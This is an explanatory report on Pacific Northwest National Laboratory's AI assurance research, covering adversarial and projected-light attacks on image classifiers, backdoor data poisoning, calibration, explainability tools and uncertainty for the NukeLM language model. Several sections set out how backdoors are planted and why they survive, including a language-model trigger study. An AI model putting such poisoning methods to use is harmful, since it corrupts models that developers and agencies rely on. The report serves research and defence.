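# PNNL research on assured and trustworthy AI for high-consequence applications

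## PNNL, its sponsors and its meaning of "assured AI"

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a research laboratory of the US Department of Energy. Battelle, a nonprofit research company, runs it for the department. PNNL's staff work mainly in Richland and Seattle, in Washington State, on subjects ranging from battery chemistry to detecting nuclear explosions. Since about 2018, some of its data scientists have also studied when a government agency can rely on a machine-learning model.

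PNNL calls this work AI assurance. AI is assured when there is evidence that it works safely, securely and as intended in its real setting. The laboratory cares most about high-consequence applications, where one wrong output can cause grave harm, such as monitoring for signs of nuclear weapons work or running a power grid.

### Where the work sits and who pays for it

PNNL has four research directorates, and AI assurance belongs to the National Security Directorate. When PNNL advertised for a new head of that directorate, it said the directorate had about 1,600 staff and a budget of more than $800 million a year. The head oversees nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, data science and foreign intelligence analysis. According to PNNL's *Foundational Data Science* page, the directorate includes the AI and Data Analytics Division, which Sharon Adams leads. None of the five groups PNNL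 lists in the division has "assurance" in its name, and AI assurance work seems to be spread across several of them.

PNNL's 2026 job posting for a *Data Scientist II* describes the work most plainly. The division seeks an "AI Assurance Researcher" to train models on high-performance computers, measure their performance on ordinary inputs and on inputs unlike their training data, and study the internal structure of large language and vision models. Applicants must be US citizens able to obtain a federal security clearance, and they will do some work in secure environments. In another 2026 posting, *Chief Data Scientist*, the division seeks someone with experience in AI safety for national security missions. PNNL therefore probably does not publish some of what it learns about failing models, and outsiders cannot tell what share of the work the published papers represent.

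PNNL launched the Center for AI @PNNL in December 2023 to coordinate AI projects across the whole laboratory. PNNL (2024) called it a "virtual research hub". Courtney (Court) Corley directs the Center, and PNNL also lists Corley as chief scientist for artificial intelligence in the AI and Data Analytics Division. Assurance is one of the Center's several interests, along with staff training, partnerships with companies, government testing of AI models and a part in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science.

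The research has more than one source of funding. One is Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the programme through which a national laboratory funds research of its own choosing. Corley co-led an LDRD investment called Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery, which brought deep learning to dozens of science and security projects. PNNL credits the investment with a marked rise in AI publications and with attracting new AI researchers.

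The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, also funds this work through its nonproliferation research office. PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021) calls explainability "a must" for nuclear nonproliferation. An analyst who tells a government that another country has tested a nuclear weapon will have to explain how they know.

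Other federal agencies, which PNNL calls sponsors, also commission work. PNNL says the division builds machine-learning software to run in the sponsors' own computing environments. Not all of PNNL's AI spending goes to assurance. For instance, the Energy Department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme sponsors a PNNL project on memory hardware for scientific AI, with a test machine that holds 15 terabytes of a new type of memory.

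### The ideas the research uses

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Most classifiers compute a score for each label and pick the label with the highest score. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until it makes few mistakes on examples that people have labelled.

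A low error rate on the training examples proves little, because the model may have memorised them. Validation means testing whether a model performs well enough for its intended use, on data it was not trained on. A developer with 1,000 labelled photographs might train on 800 and hold out the other 200. If the model gets 99% of the 800 right but only 70% of the 200, then 70% is the better estimate of how it will perform on new photographs. Even that estimate holds only for photographs like the 200. If all 1,000 are from summer, the test does not show how well the model recognises signs under snow.

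Validation of this sort also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In symbols, take a classifier f and an input x that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for some measure of the size of the change, and the limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. If each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255 and the measure is the largest change to any one pixel, then ε = 8 means that no pixel may move by more than 8 steps, which a person would hardly notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internal numbers and use them to compute which change will do the most damage. An attacker who can only send inputs and observe the outputs is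 limited to a black-box attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites known cases in which altered images made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model learns, for example by relabelling some photographs of stop signs. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the attacker could add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker on them, all labelled "speed limit". The trained model would then read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with the sticker. Testing the model on held-out photographs will not expose the problem unless some of them show the sticker.

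Besides a label, a classifier usually gives a confidence, and users want to know what it is worth. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error measures the gap over all predictions. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

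ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If we add another 300 predictions at 60% confidence to those 100, and 180 of the new ones are correct, the second bin has no gap and the error for the whole set is (100/400) × 0.20 = 0.05. A low average error can hide a poorly calibrated bin, and here that bin holds the confident answers, which a busy analyst is least likely to check. Calibration is part of uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong.

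Explainability covers methods that show which parts of an input or model led to an output. PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) introduces the subject with a standard example, telling wolves from huskies. A classifier trained on photographs in which most of the wolves stand in snow may do very well on held-out photographs from the same collection. An explanation method that highlights the pixels behind each decision would show that the classifier relies on the snow and largely ignores the animal, and will therefore label a husky in snow as a wolf.

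### PNNL's definition, in 2020 and in 2026

PNNL states what it means by assurance on its website's page about artificial intelligence. The December 2020 version of the page, *Artificial Intelligence*, described research on assuring the "safety, security, interpretability, explainability, and general robustness" of AI systems in real-world use. In the November 2026 version, PNNL kept the first four qualities but changed "general robustness" to "general strength", which it says includes cybersecurity architectures and frameworks. PNNL also added that it applies such frameworks to harden models and their pipelines against attack.

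In both versions, failures come from flaws in design and development or from malicious adversaries. I think this is the most useful part of the definition.

A user needs to know about a flaw in a model whether an adversary put it there, as with a backdoor, or it arose without one, as with the wolf detector that relies on snow.

The change from "robustness" to "strength" probably means little, since PNNL still writes "robustness" in the next paragraph of the 2026 page, and the 2020 page already had the heading "Building stronger AI systems". "Robustness" does have a technical sense that "strength" lacks. Vassilev and colleagues use it for the ability of machine-learning systems to withstand attacks on their security and privacy. The addition of cybersecurity is more substantial because a cybersecurity framework typically deals with a whole computer system, including who may log in and how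 staff notice an intrusion. It therefore extends assurance from the model to the software and people around it. PNNL had taken this wider view by May 2024, when it described AI assurance as techniques to "verify and validate" that AI systems do what people expect, together with controls that let users trust all the software involved.

Since late October 2026, several headlines on PNNL's site have used "SI" where PNNL used to write "AI", as in "SI-Powered Grid Planning". On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that federal agencies must now say "super intelligence", or SI, and that the legal definition stays the same. The order is probably why PNNL changed its wording, and the new term does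 not signal a different technology.

Both versions of the definition name the qualities PNNL wants to assure, but neither specifies how robust or well calibrated a model must be before an agency should use it. That is reasonable, because an error rate acceptable for sorting documents would be too high for a grid controller. Vassilev and colleagues likewise decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends so much on the use. "Assured" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has named the application and the test.

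### The comments to NIST

PNNL researchers have also tried to influence the vocabulary others use. In March 2023 NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. NIST took public comments until the end of September. Nine PNNL researchers responded, including Corley and the data scientist Luke Richards, who was first author. According to PNNL's *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards* (2023), they urged NIST to widen its terms from adversarial machine learning to the whole field of secure AI. Richards argued that researchers and their sponsors turn to NIST for precise definitions, and that shared definitions can support frameworks for testing. PNNL's article does not list the terms the team wanted.

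NIST published a finished edition in January 2024 and a new one in March 2025. The 2025 edition partly meets the PNNL team's request. It covers attacks through the supply chain, such as a poisoned model that a developer downloads and builds on, and it has a section on the security of AI agents. It also considers the software around a model, including cases where the model can access private data or act through tools. But its title and subject are still adversarial machine learning, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker. PNNL's definition of assurance includes those flaws, so the NIST vocabulary covers only one of the two causes of failure in that definition.

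No evidence shows that PNNL's comments led to the wider coverage. The NIST authors thank the draft's commenters without naming them. Language models and agents also came into wide use between the draft and the 2025 edition, so any taxonomy of attacks would have had to cover them anyway.

### Assuring AI and using AI for security

PNNL both tests AI systems and uses AI as a security tool. The two are easy to confuse, and PNNL's AI page mentions threat detection and assurance in the same sentence. PNNL scientists have used generative AI and machine learning to study the complicated chemistry of radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion. This is a security use of AI because the aim is to learn about the debris. An assurance study of the same model would measure how often its answers are wrong and whether its confidence drops when a sample is unlike anything in its training data. PNNL's work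 with the University of Texas at El Paso on a model to protect data from breaches is also a security project. CrossCheck, an interactive tool for examining how models perform, serves assurance.

A practical way to tell security studies from assurance studies is to look at what they measure. A study is about security if its main result is the number of intrusions a model caught, and about assurance if its main result is how often an attacker could make the model miss one. The two overlap, because anyone who builds an intrusion detector will report its accuracy on held-out data, which is a modest form of validation. That accuracy measures how the detector handles traffic like the test traffic, but not how it performs when an intruder adapts to it.

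Adversary emulation means re-creating a known cyberattack in a test environment to check defences. Using an AI model to do this raises both kinds of question. The security team wants to know whether the emulated attack matches the real one closely enough to test their defences. Assurance also requires checking whether the model carries out the steps it reports and stays inside the test environment.

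## Attacks on image classifiers, 2018 to 2023

In its early assurance research, PNNL often attacked image classifiers to see how they fail. Three studies between 2018 and 2023 each gave the attacker a different power: shining light on an object, tampering with the training data, or changing only some of a model's inputs.

### Projected light

Before 2018, most researchers studying adversarial examples assumed that the attacker could edit the digital image before it reached the classifier, which is hard if the image comes straight from a guarded camera. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) asked whether an attacker could shine light on the object instead. The light does not permanently alter the object, and the attacker can switch it off. PNNL funded the work through LDRD.

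Nichols and Jasper set up a projector and an ordinary web camera in an office. Their classifier was a ResNet, a common type of image network, which sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They projected a black grid containing one coloured square. In a black-box attack, a search program varied the square's position and colour and kept the variants that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer. With a printed picture of a horse on the wall, the probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car, the probability of "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and the classifier called the car a truck.

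They then ran a more careful test on ten toy figures, one for each class. They made the projected background white, dimmed the projector with a filter, and placed each figure where the classifier recognised it best. The light reduced the probability of the correct class for six of the ten figures, although the truck's probability fell only to about 83%. The probabilities for the automobile, bird, horse and ship stayed very close to 100%.

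In the first tests, the attack had disrupted two classes, automobile and horse. Nichols and Jasper had used a different toy car, a printed horse and different lighting in those tests. The result clearly depended a lot on the object and the set-up, so six in ten is not a success rate to expect elsewhere.

Most of the attack's effect came from plain white light, which cut the average probability of "cat" from 99% to 1% and of "airplane" from 100% to 15%. The patterns tried by the search averaged 2% and 13%. The search clearly beat white light on average only for the dog, where the probability averaged 39% with the search and 51% with white light. These averages slightly understate how well the search worked, because they include the poor patterns it tried along the way. But even its best pattern for the dog, out of 200 photographs, left the probability at 12%, and squares in random positions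 lowered it to as little as 14% in only 20 photographs.

For an agency's purposes, I take this mainly as evidence that the classifier was fragile when the lighting changed. Under PNNL's definition of assurance, that is a design flaw, and an ordinary change such as turning on a lamp could expose it without any adversary.

The 2018 method also kept the camera, projector and object in fixed positions, a limit that later projector attacks have overcome. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *CAPAA* that even small changes in camera position can greatly weaken projector attacks. They tested a more robust method in ten set-ups and seven camera positions. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) computed a single pattern that works from many viewpoints and against several classifiers. They rate the 2018 squares as easy to see and their own pattern as hard to see.

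### Backdoors in the training data

Developers often train a model on a large public dataset and then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of their own. An attacker who tampers with the public data could plant a backdoor. Researchers had already shown this works, but each team poisoned its data differently, so nobody could compare the results. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) varied one factor at a time in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, a joint study by Western Washington University and PNNL.

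The experiments used three architectures (ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and photographs of five kinds of flower). The four triggers were a black square in a fixed place, a black square in a random place, faint stripes across the whole image, and a faint pattern computed from the dataset. Each class served in turn as the attacker's target label. The datasets have 15 classes in all, so the main comparison had 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 runs.

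The attacker needs to alter very few images. In the paper's worked example, the flower dataset has 4,003 training images, of which 675 are sunflowers. The attacker replaces a tenth of the sunflowers, rounded down to 67, with pictures of other flowers that carry the trigger and the label "sunflower". The altered share of the whole dataset is

67 / 4,003 ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%.

Truong and colleagues measured success as the share of triggered test images that the model gave the attacker's label. It exceeded 60% in 10 of the 24 combinations of architecture, dataset and trigger. The highest figure was 90%, for stripes on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, and the lowest was 6%. These are the results for the fixed black square, before and after the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean data:

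| Architecture | Flowers, before | Flowers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% | 74% | 4% |
| NasNet | 65% | 18% | 74% | 9% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 5% | 67% | 5% |

Accuracy on clean images was almost no use for detecting the attacks. For ResNet-50 on flowers, attack success ranged from 24% to 75% depending on the trigger, but clean accuracy stayed between 87% and 89%.

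Retraining on clean data worked much better as a defence, without reducing accuracy. With NasNet, however, the black square still worked on almost one flower image in five after retraining, so Truong and colleagues' conclusion that a few rounds can make backdoors "ineffective" is too strong for that model. Ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of this, since a model that is 87% accurate on five types of flower gives any particular wrong label to roughly 3% of images. Retraining also sometimes failed when the trigger covered the whole image and was plainly visible, which matters for datasets too large for anyone to look through.

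The researchers also tried changing the original training. Adding a penalty on how the network groups images internally cut the average attack success rate against ResNet-50 on flower images from 82% to 51%, with little loss of accuracy. Another method, Manifold Mixup, gave no protection.

The attacker in this study did not try to make the attack survive retraining, but later attackers have. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a model's weights but barely affects others, depending on the architecture. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that persists even when a developer uses clean images to train a new model to copy the compromised one, a process that almost eliminates ordinary backdoors.

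### Mixing in clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing clean examples with poisoned ones in a training set can also make a backdoor stronger.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels to the training set, that figure rose to 60.5%.

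This happens because the poisoned images are ambiguous. Every digit from 0 to 4 in the original training set has both the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to associate the label with either the digit's shape or the patch. It relied largely on the shape and labelled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without a patch, which any routine test would catch. The clean digits rule out the shape, leaving the patch as the feature that predicts a 7. The backdoor therefore already existed for the digits 0 to 4, and the clean data hid it by confining it to images with the patch. The clean data also extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

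Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

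This is consistent with the 2020 result because the order of training is different. In a mixture, the poisoned examples stay in the training data until the end, so the network has to fit both clean and poisoned examples, which differ by the trigger. Truong and colleagues retrained their models on clean images alone, so the response to the trigger was no longer reinforced and mostly faded. The clean set had no triggered images with the right labels to correct that response directly, which may be why some of the backdoor survived in NasNet.

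The poisoned flower dataset was already the kind of mixture that Clarke and colleagues describe. Truong's team kept the original of each altered photograph in the dataset under its correct label, so the model was trained on the same flowers with and without the trigger.

A developer therefore cannot show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model only on that batch and finding no harm. The share of poisoned data may also be a poor measure of risk. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data was included. Their own experiments used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and they did not test the effect in pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model.

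### Attackers who control only some inputs

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023), funded by LDRD, examines how much safer a model is when an attacker can change only part of its input rather than all of it. For example, a model might take 500 numbers from several sensors, while the attacker can reach only the sensor that supplies 50 of them.

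The researchers attacked three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet for CIFAR-10, and a larger ResNet for ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. For each test image, they randomly chose which inputs the attacker could change. They then ran a standard white-box attack, which repeatedly adjusts those inputs in the direction that most increases the model's error while keeping the total change within the budget ε. The attack's success rate fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the inputs.

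The results for different numbers of inputs followed almost the same curve once the researchers rescaled the budget:

success ≈ g(ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p > 1.

Here dim X is the number of inputs and dim V is the number the attacker can change. The function g is increasing and differs from model to model, and Godfrey and colleagues did not look for a formula for it. The number p sets the norm used to measure the size of a change. The maximum norm, the largest change to any one input, has p = ∞ and so q = 1. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, has p = 2 and q = 2.

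The same rule follows from a very simple model. Take a classifier that computes a score from n inputs,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and chooses between two labels according to whether the score is positive or negative. To change the label, the attacker must push the score past zero, which means moving it by at least |f(x)|.

Suppose the attacker controls d of the inputs. Under the maximum norm, the best attack moves each of them by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

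ε × (the sum of |wᵢ| over the d inputs).

If the d inputs are chosen at random, this sum is on average d/n of the sum over all n inputs. The attacker therefore does about as well as one who controls all n inputs with a budget of ε · d/n.

Under the Euclidean norm, the best attack makes larger changes to the inputs with larger weights, and the score moves by

ε × √(the sum of wᵢ² over the d inputs).

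The sum of squares is again about d/n of the total, so the square root is multiplied by about √(d/n). For other values of p, the same argument gives a factor of (d/n)^(1/q).

If an attacker can change only 50 of 500 inputs, d/n is 0.1. The effective budget is 0.1ε under the maximum norm and √0.1 · ε ≈ 0.32ε under the Euclidean norm. The reduction is smaller under the Euclidean norm because the attacker can use the whole budget on the 50 inputs. If ε is 8 brightness steps under the maximum norm, the restricted attacker does about as well as one who can change every pixel by 0.8 of a step. To make up for the restriction, the attacker would need a budget of 80 steps, which a person would probably notice.

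The rule fitted all three classifiers closely, even though real networks are not linear. Godfrey and colleagues take this as support for the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly near any given input. The rule partly fails at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of all the changes. The best attack on the linear model then changes only the input with the largest weight, and a random selection may not include that input.

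The random selection is also the main reason to use the formula cautiously. A skilled attacker would choose the inputs that matter most. If 50 of the 500 inputs carried half the total weight in the linear model, an attacker who controlled them would have an effective budget of 0.5ε under the maximum norm, five times what the formula gives. In a system with several sensors, a real attacker gets control of one particular sensor rather than a random tenth of the inputs, and the model may depend heavily on that sensor. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that some subspaces (sets of directions in which the attacker can change the input) probably allow more successful attacks than random ones. Their formula is useful for a first estimate, but an agency should still test an attack on the sensor it is worried about.

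The formula compares attackers who control different shares of the same model's inputs. It does not show that models with more inputs are safer, because a model with more inputs has a different curve g. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of input size directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, with and without defences, and let the attacker change every pixel.

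Larger images were easier to attack. For the most robust network at each resolution, going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels cut the distortion needed for a 90% attack success rate by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. Distortion here is the average squared change per pixel, so the typical change to a pixel shrank by a factor of about 2.4 on the first dataset and roughly 4.5 or more on the second. Higher resolution usually made the networks more accurate on unaltered images, so an agency that chose a resolution by accuracy alone could choose a model that is easier to fool.

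The cause of adversarial examples is still unknown. Some theories hold that they are unavoidable in spaces with many dimensions, but these theories assume that the images of each class spread widely through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images occupy very small regions of it. They did not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks is responsible.

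## Explanations, uncertainty and model testing for analysts, 2017 to 2023

PNNL's Trusted and Responsible AI project developed interactive software to help analysts decide whether to act on a model's answers. The software is for people who use models, in testing and after deployment, rather than for developers during training. According to PNNL's *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, current ways of evaluating AI can mislead scientists into developing models that are biased, opaque or unfit for operational use.

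The project judges models by four criteria: accountability, transparency, fairness and robustness. An accountable model has proved reliable in key circumstances. A transparent model lets users explore its behaviour and find where it fails. A fair model works equally well for different groups, such as the subpopulations its outputs affect, and a robust one handles variations in its input data.

PNNL's list of the project's publications goes back to 2017, when Dustin Arendt and Svitlana Volkova presented ESTEEM, a framework for visualising embeddings from social media across place and time. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or other piece of data.

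### What a single score hides

Developers often sum up a classifier in one number, the F1 score. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose one model has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. Both have an F1 score of 0.72, but the first misses 40% of the real cases, while 40% of the second's alarms are false. An agency looking for rare signs of weapons work would probably choose the second model. An agency with few analysts to follow up alarms might choose the first.

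CrossCheck, one of the project's tools, lets users examine the individual results behind such scores (Arendt, Huang and colleagues, *CrossCheck*, 2020). The user loads a table in which each row is a test item, with columns for the model, its answer, the correct answer and any other property of interest. The user then picks two columns to form a grid, such as training data against test data. Each cell contains a small bar chart of a third column, such as the type of error. Clicking on a bar shows the items it represents, and the user can attach notes to them.

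In one demonstration, the researchers trained models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. A model trained on news had an F1 score of 92.5 (out of 100) on other news, but only 40.1 and 11.9 on two sets of social media posts. The researchers used CrossCheck to see what kinds of errors the models made, which the scores alone don't show. Models trained on news marked too many words as names in social media posts, while models trained on social media mislabelled organisations in news.

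Another demonstration compared two teams' models for rating, from 0 to 1, how much a post resembled clickbait. One team's models had far larger errors. The grid showed that they scored almost every post near 0 or 1 and none in the middle of the scale.

CrossCheck's developers ran these demonstrations themselves and did not measure whether people choose better models with the tool than without it. They designed it with and for data scientists, and it runs inside a programming notebook, so it is a less obvious fit for the analysts the project is meant to serve. Arendt and colleagues also suggest using CrossCheck on unlabelled data by looking at where models agree, but models with similar training data may well make the same mistakes.

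### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

A user who can see a model's mistakes may still trust it too much or too little. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested whether visual explanations help users avoid these errors. They define appropriate trust as following a model's recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overtrust is following a wrong recommendation, and undertrust is rejecting a correct one.

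In the experiment, 33 PNNL staff played assistant botanists. A simple classifier with 71% accuracy proposed one of ten species for each leaf, and the participant decided whether to follow its suggestion. The explanation was a set of leaves from the training data, some similar to the leaf in question and some from the species most easily confused with it. Participants saw these examples either as greyscale photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of the 14 measurements the classifier used. The examples appeared in a grid, a tree or a network graph.

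Two no-explanation controls, one for photographs and one for rose charts, brought the number of conditions to eight. Each of the 33 participants judged 27 leaves in each condition, for a total of 7,128 decisions. The classifier identified 20 of every 27 leaves correctly, so anyone who always followed it would have made good decisions 74% of the time.

Yang and colleagues report that every type of explanation reduced overtrust and increased appropriate trust, typically by 0.84 standard deviations over no explanation. The choice of picture had a larger effect, with photographs ahead of rose charts by about 1.9 standard deviations. With the best explanations, participants made almost no bad decisions. Rose charts did not clearly reduce undertrust. Participants found the grid the easiest rose-chart layout to understand, but they made better decisions with the tree.

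The photographs were more useful than the rose charts, even though they were less faithful to the model. The rose charts showed the information that the classifier used, while the photographs contained details that it never had. A likely reason is that participants could use the photographs like a field guide and identify the leaf themselves. The control conditions had no such reference pictures, so the study cannot separate the benefit of understanding the classifier from the benefit of having more evidence about the leaf. This limits how far the findings apply to an agency whose data, such as radiation measurements, are hard to interpret by eye.

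Participants also learned after every decision whether the classifier was right, and this feedback strongly affected their trust. An analyst looking for secret nuclear work may not learn whether a classifier was right for years, if ever.

Arendt, who worked on the study, also co-wrote *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020), which argues that the focus on trust is too narrow and has drawn researchers away from proven empirical methods for studying people and explanations. This criticism applies only partly to the leaf study, which measured what people decided as well as how they felt.

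### Testing models when events are rare

In nuclear nonproliferation, the events of interest are rare and labelled data are scarce. At a conference session in May 2023, researchers from PNNL and the Sandia, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories discussed how this affects testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual test on randomly held-out data can mislead.

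If an agency has 10,000 records, of which 10 show a real event, and holds out a random fifth for testing, the test set will contain two events on average. The chance that it contains none is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With two events, the measured detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that never raises an alarm will be about 99.9% accurate.

Some testing problems would remain even with a larger test set. If all 10 events came from the same site, a random split would put that site in both the training and the test data, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model performs at other sites. Developers with little data also tend to reuse their test set. Each time they adjust a model after seeing its score, some information about the test leaks into the model and the score becomes too optimistic. Conditions also change after deployment, so Anderson and colleagues recommend continued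 monitoring, for example by rechecking calibration.

Experts can also check a model by using its explanations to judge whether it relied on sensible evidence, which requires fewer labelled events. Oak Ridge's contribution to the session shows how this check can fail.

The Oak Ridge team classified spectrograms, pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good model to rely on features that would appear as vertical stripes in a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Saliency maps for a model trained only on everyday photographs sometimes showed these stripes, but the team found that the model had classified the spectrograms as "curtains".

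The map was probably accurate, since curtains have vertical folds. But an expert would have been wrong to infer from the right-looking stripes that the model understood the signal. Experts who check an explanation therefore also need to see the prediction and, ideally, cases where the model is wrong.

The same team reported that adding random noise inside the network made its classifier more robust to noisy inputs. At one noise level, accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, but at another it fell from 56% to 53%. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test used as few as 32 examples, in which case the fall was a difference of one example.

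### NukeLM and uncertainty between related categories

Analysts who follow other countries' nuclear research have far more papers than they can read, and keyword searches miss relevant ones. PNNL's contribution to the session, *NUKELM* (Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues, 2021), describes a language model built to sort these papers. The nonproliferation research office funded the work.

The researchers started with RoBERTa, a general language model trained to fill in missing words. They continued this training on about 1.5 million abstracts from the Energy Department's research database, hiding 15% of the words or word fragments for the model to predict. They tested a smaller version of RoBERTa on a sentence about reactors that use "heavy water". Before the extra training, its most likely word after "heavy" was "metal", and "water" had a probability of only 13%. After the training, the probability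 of "water" was 96%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the larger version, NukeLM, on about 200,000 labelled abstracts that were not in its earlier training data. The two tasks were to choose an abstract's subject category and to decide whether that category related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel.

The extra training raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.0% on the first task and from 95.1% to 95.7% on the second. Burke and colleagues call the second gain minor, and they trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Only about 12% of the fine-tuning abstracts related to the fuel cycle, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 88% of the time. Recall, the share of relevant abstracts a model finds, is therefore more informative here than accuracy, and NukeLM's recall rose from 77%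 to 80%.

The labels also came from the database's subject categories, not from any sign of weapons work. NukeLM can help an analyst find papers on nuclear subjects, but the test did not cover finding suspicious ones.

For assurance, analysts need to know how far they can rely on NukeLM's probabilities. An ordinary classifier gives one set of probabilities, perhaps 70% for one category and 20% for another. Belief matching, a method that other researchers published in 2020, trains the network to give a distribution over such sets, so its output also shows how uncertain the 70% is.

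The original belief matching method does not account for how closely some categories are related. If a model is uncertain whether a paper belongs in "nuclear fuels" or "nuclear fuel cycle and fuel materials", an analyst will want to read it either way. Uncertainty between "nuclear fuels" and "coal" is more of a problem. Hollis extended belief matching to account for these relationships in *Statistical Methods for Nonproliferation and Counterproliferation* (2023). One of the two extensions, hierarchical correlated belief matching, also arranges the categories in groups. Hollis was a doctoral student at North Carolina State University, and PNNL's Karl Pazdernik, who had helped build NukeLM, advised the project.

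The PNNL work compared this version with plain belief matching and with dropout. Dropout runs the network many times on the same text, each time with a different random part of it switched off, and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first tuned all three methods to a similar expected calibration error. Anderson and colleagues give these results:

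| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Coverage | Ranking accuracy | Sampling time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 68.3% | 0.129 | 70.4% | 0.120 | 2.47 |
| Hierarchical version | 67.3% | 0.132 | 79.5% | 0.479 | 1.47 |
| Dropout | 68.7% | 0.131 | 83.3% | 0.266 | 216.75 |

For each text, a method produces a set of credible categories. Coverage is the share of texts for which this set includes the correct category. Out of 1,000 abstracts, the correct category would be missing for about 296 with plain belief matching, 205 with the hierarchical version and 167 with dropout.

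Dropout makes 38 fewer misses per 1,000 than the hierarchical version but takes about 147 times as long. An analyst who sorts new papers all day would probably prefer the hierarchical version, while someone with a fixed archive and no deadline could use dropout, which takes three and a half hours. The hierarchical version also has the best ranking accuracy, which seems to measure how well the order of the categories reflects their relations. If so, its second and third suggestions should make more sense to a reader.

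A method can always raise its coverage by offering longer lists, and a list of all 60 categories would have 100% coverage. The table does not give the length of the lists, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from making them longer. All three methods were also rather poorly calibrated at these settings, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers chose the settings for a fair comparison, so each method might do better with settings chosen for it individually.

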